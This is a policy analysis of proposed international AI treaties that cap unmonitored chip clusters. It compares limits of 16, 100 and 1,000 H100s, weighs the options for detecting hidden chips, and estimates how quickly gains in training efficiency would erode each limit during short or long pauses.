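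Aguirre would enforce cluster limits partly by building into each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. The chip would not work with any others. This would make a limit of any size much easier to enforce, but it would not affect chips without the feature, including those that smugglers or governments had already hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in each draft and found none for detecting hidden chips in Aguirre's proposal or in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues. *A Narrow Path* includes detection by satellite, aircraft and checks on electricity use. MIRI's draft adds whistleblower protection, interviews and monitoring of where AI researchers work. It has the lowest limit and the most thorough search, but that search may still be too weak to find clusters of 16 chips.

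### Is 16 too low?

Critics say that 16 H100s are far too few to be dangerous. One calculated that 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run of 2025, and argued that the limit could be higher because runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. This critic wanted a cheater to need about 50 years to reach the frontier and, after allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods, arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s.

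MIRI accepts part of this. It thinks today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for the agreement, and it deliberately set the threshold for its training ban well below them. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI also imagines that negotiations would delay the agreement until one or two years after the draft. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve as much as a run 3 to 9 times larger at the time of the draft.

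The critic's allowance for better methods is the weakest part of the calculation. At the usual estimates of progress, a tenfold improvement takes only two to six years. If methods improved twofold every year, then after about ten years a cluster of 64 H100s could match GPT-6 Astra's training run with one year of training.

Sixteen chips also look less harmless since Magic matched a leading open-weight base model in 2026 with roughly 1.5×10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about nine months. MIRI's draft would have allowed that run with the inspectors' permission. The result doesn't show that 16 chips can produce a frontier system, but they may not fall far short of what some models worth worrying about require.

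Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest an even lower limit of about eight H100s in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the book's companion website, argues that a limit set too low would keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects, while one set too high would mean everyone dies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's draft on the same site, notes that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, but judges it probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues also say that the limit might have to come down to eight.

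Comparing the mistakes of setting the limit too high and too low gives a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify a particular number. The same reasoning would favour four chips over eight and one over four. It also leaves out the drawbacks of a rule that inspectors can't enforce. If they look for clusters of nine chips, they have less time to look for the clusters of 5,000 that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide.

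A government that is already hiding chips would build the largest site it thought it could conceal, whether the legal limit was 16 chips or 1,000. The limit matters more for companies and individuals who want to stay within the law, and for what inspectors have to prove when they find unregistered chips. Finding 500 unregistered H100s would be enough to establish a violation under MIRI's draft, but under Aguirre's, inspectors would also have to prove that the owner was using them together with other chips.

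The other argument for a low limit is that small clusters can work together, and may get better at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, within a decade inspectors could be unable to detect frontier runs physically. It also describes a stronger objection from a critic, Mueller, that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling all computing infrastructure. On that view, no limit on clusters would work for long. So far, the largest published distributed training run has used about one two-thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

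### Limits for a short pause and a long one

How long a limit stays effective depends on how fast training methods improve. The table shows how long it would be before one cluster at each limit could match GPT-6 Astra's run in a year or less of training. It also shows how many such clusters a violator would need to repeat that run during a two-year pause with today's methods, including the efficiency lost by training at separate sites.

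| Largest unmonitored cluster | Linked clusters needed in a two-year pause | 1.5-fold yearly gain | 2-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 17,000 | 21 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 1,700 | 16 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 100 | 11 years | 6 years | 4 years |

In a pause of one or two years, a single cluster at any of these limits would be far too small to match the frontier. But a limit of 1,000 H100s looks too high to prevent developers from linking clusters to do so. A hundred sites of that size could together complete the training run. Each would have enough memory for a model with 5 trillion weights and would draw only about a megawatt, so satellites would rarely detect it. With a limit of 100 H100s, a violator would need 1,700 sites, and each could hold only about 500 billion weights.

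A limit of about 100 H100s, with a matching memory limit of 8,000 gigabytes, therefore seems to fit a short pause best. It would exempt most university labs and give inspectors fewer places to check. MIRI's 120 days for finding and registering every cluster above 16 H100s would use up a third of a one-year pause. Scher and colleagues suggest an alternative in which governments declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and then progressively smaller ones. They warn that this gives states more opportunities to hide chips, but in a short pause, starting with the largest sites would quickly remove most of the compute.

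The main drawback of a 100-chip limit compared with a 16-chip limit is that it allows faster post-training. A cluster of 100 H100s would reach MIRI's 10^23 limit in about a month. Governments mainly worried about people improving existing open-weight models would have a reason to choose the lower limit even for a short pause, although it would delay the violation by only five months.

A pause of decades needs the lowest limit that inspectors can enforce, and 16 chips is a reasonable place to start. But the number of chips matters less than how fast training methods improve. If methods improved twofold a year, halving the limit from 16 to 8 would gain one year. For a 16-chip limit to last 30 years by the test in the table, methods would have to improve by less than about 33 percent a year. If a dangerous model takes more compute than GPT-6 Astra, the limits last longer, by about three years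 for every tenfold increase in compute if methods improve twofold a year.

Scher and colleagues therefore combine the limit with a ban on research that would make training much more efficient. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. They want to keep the ban as narrow as possible. Checking compliance should be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes one by Scher that examines more than 20 ways to do this, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher considers whistleblower protection the easiest place to start.

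If research continued anyway, the draft would let the coalition lower the limit. Its director-general could do so immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of the United States and China. The coalition couldn't keep lowering the limit indefinitely. At a threefold gain each year, in about ten years a single H100 could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in a year or less, and consumer computers could do the same not long after. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.
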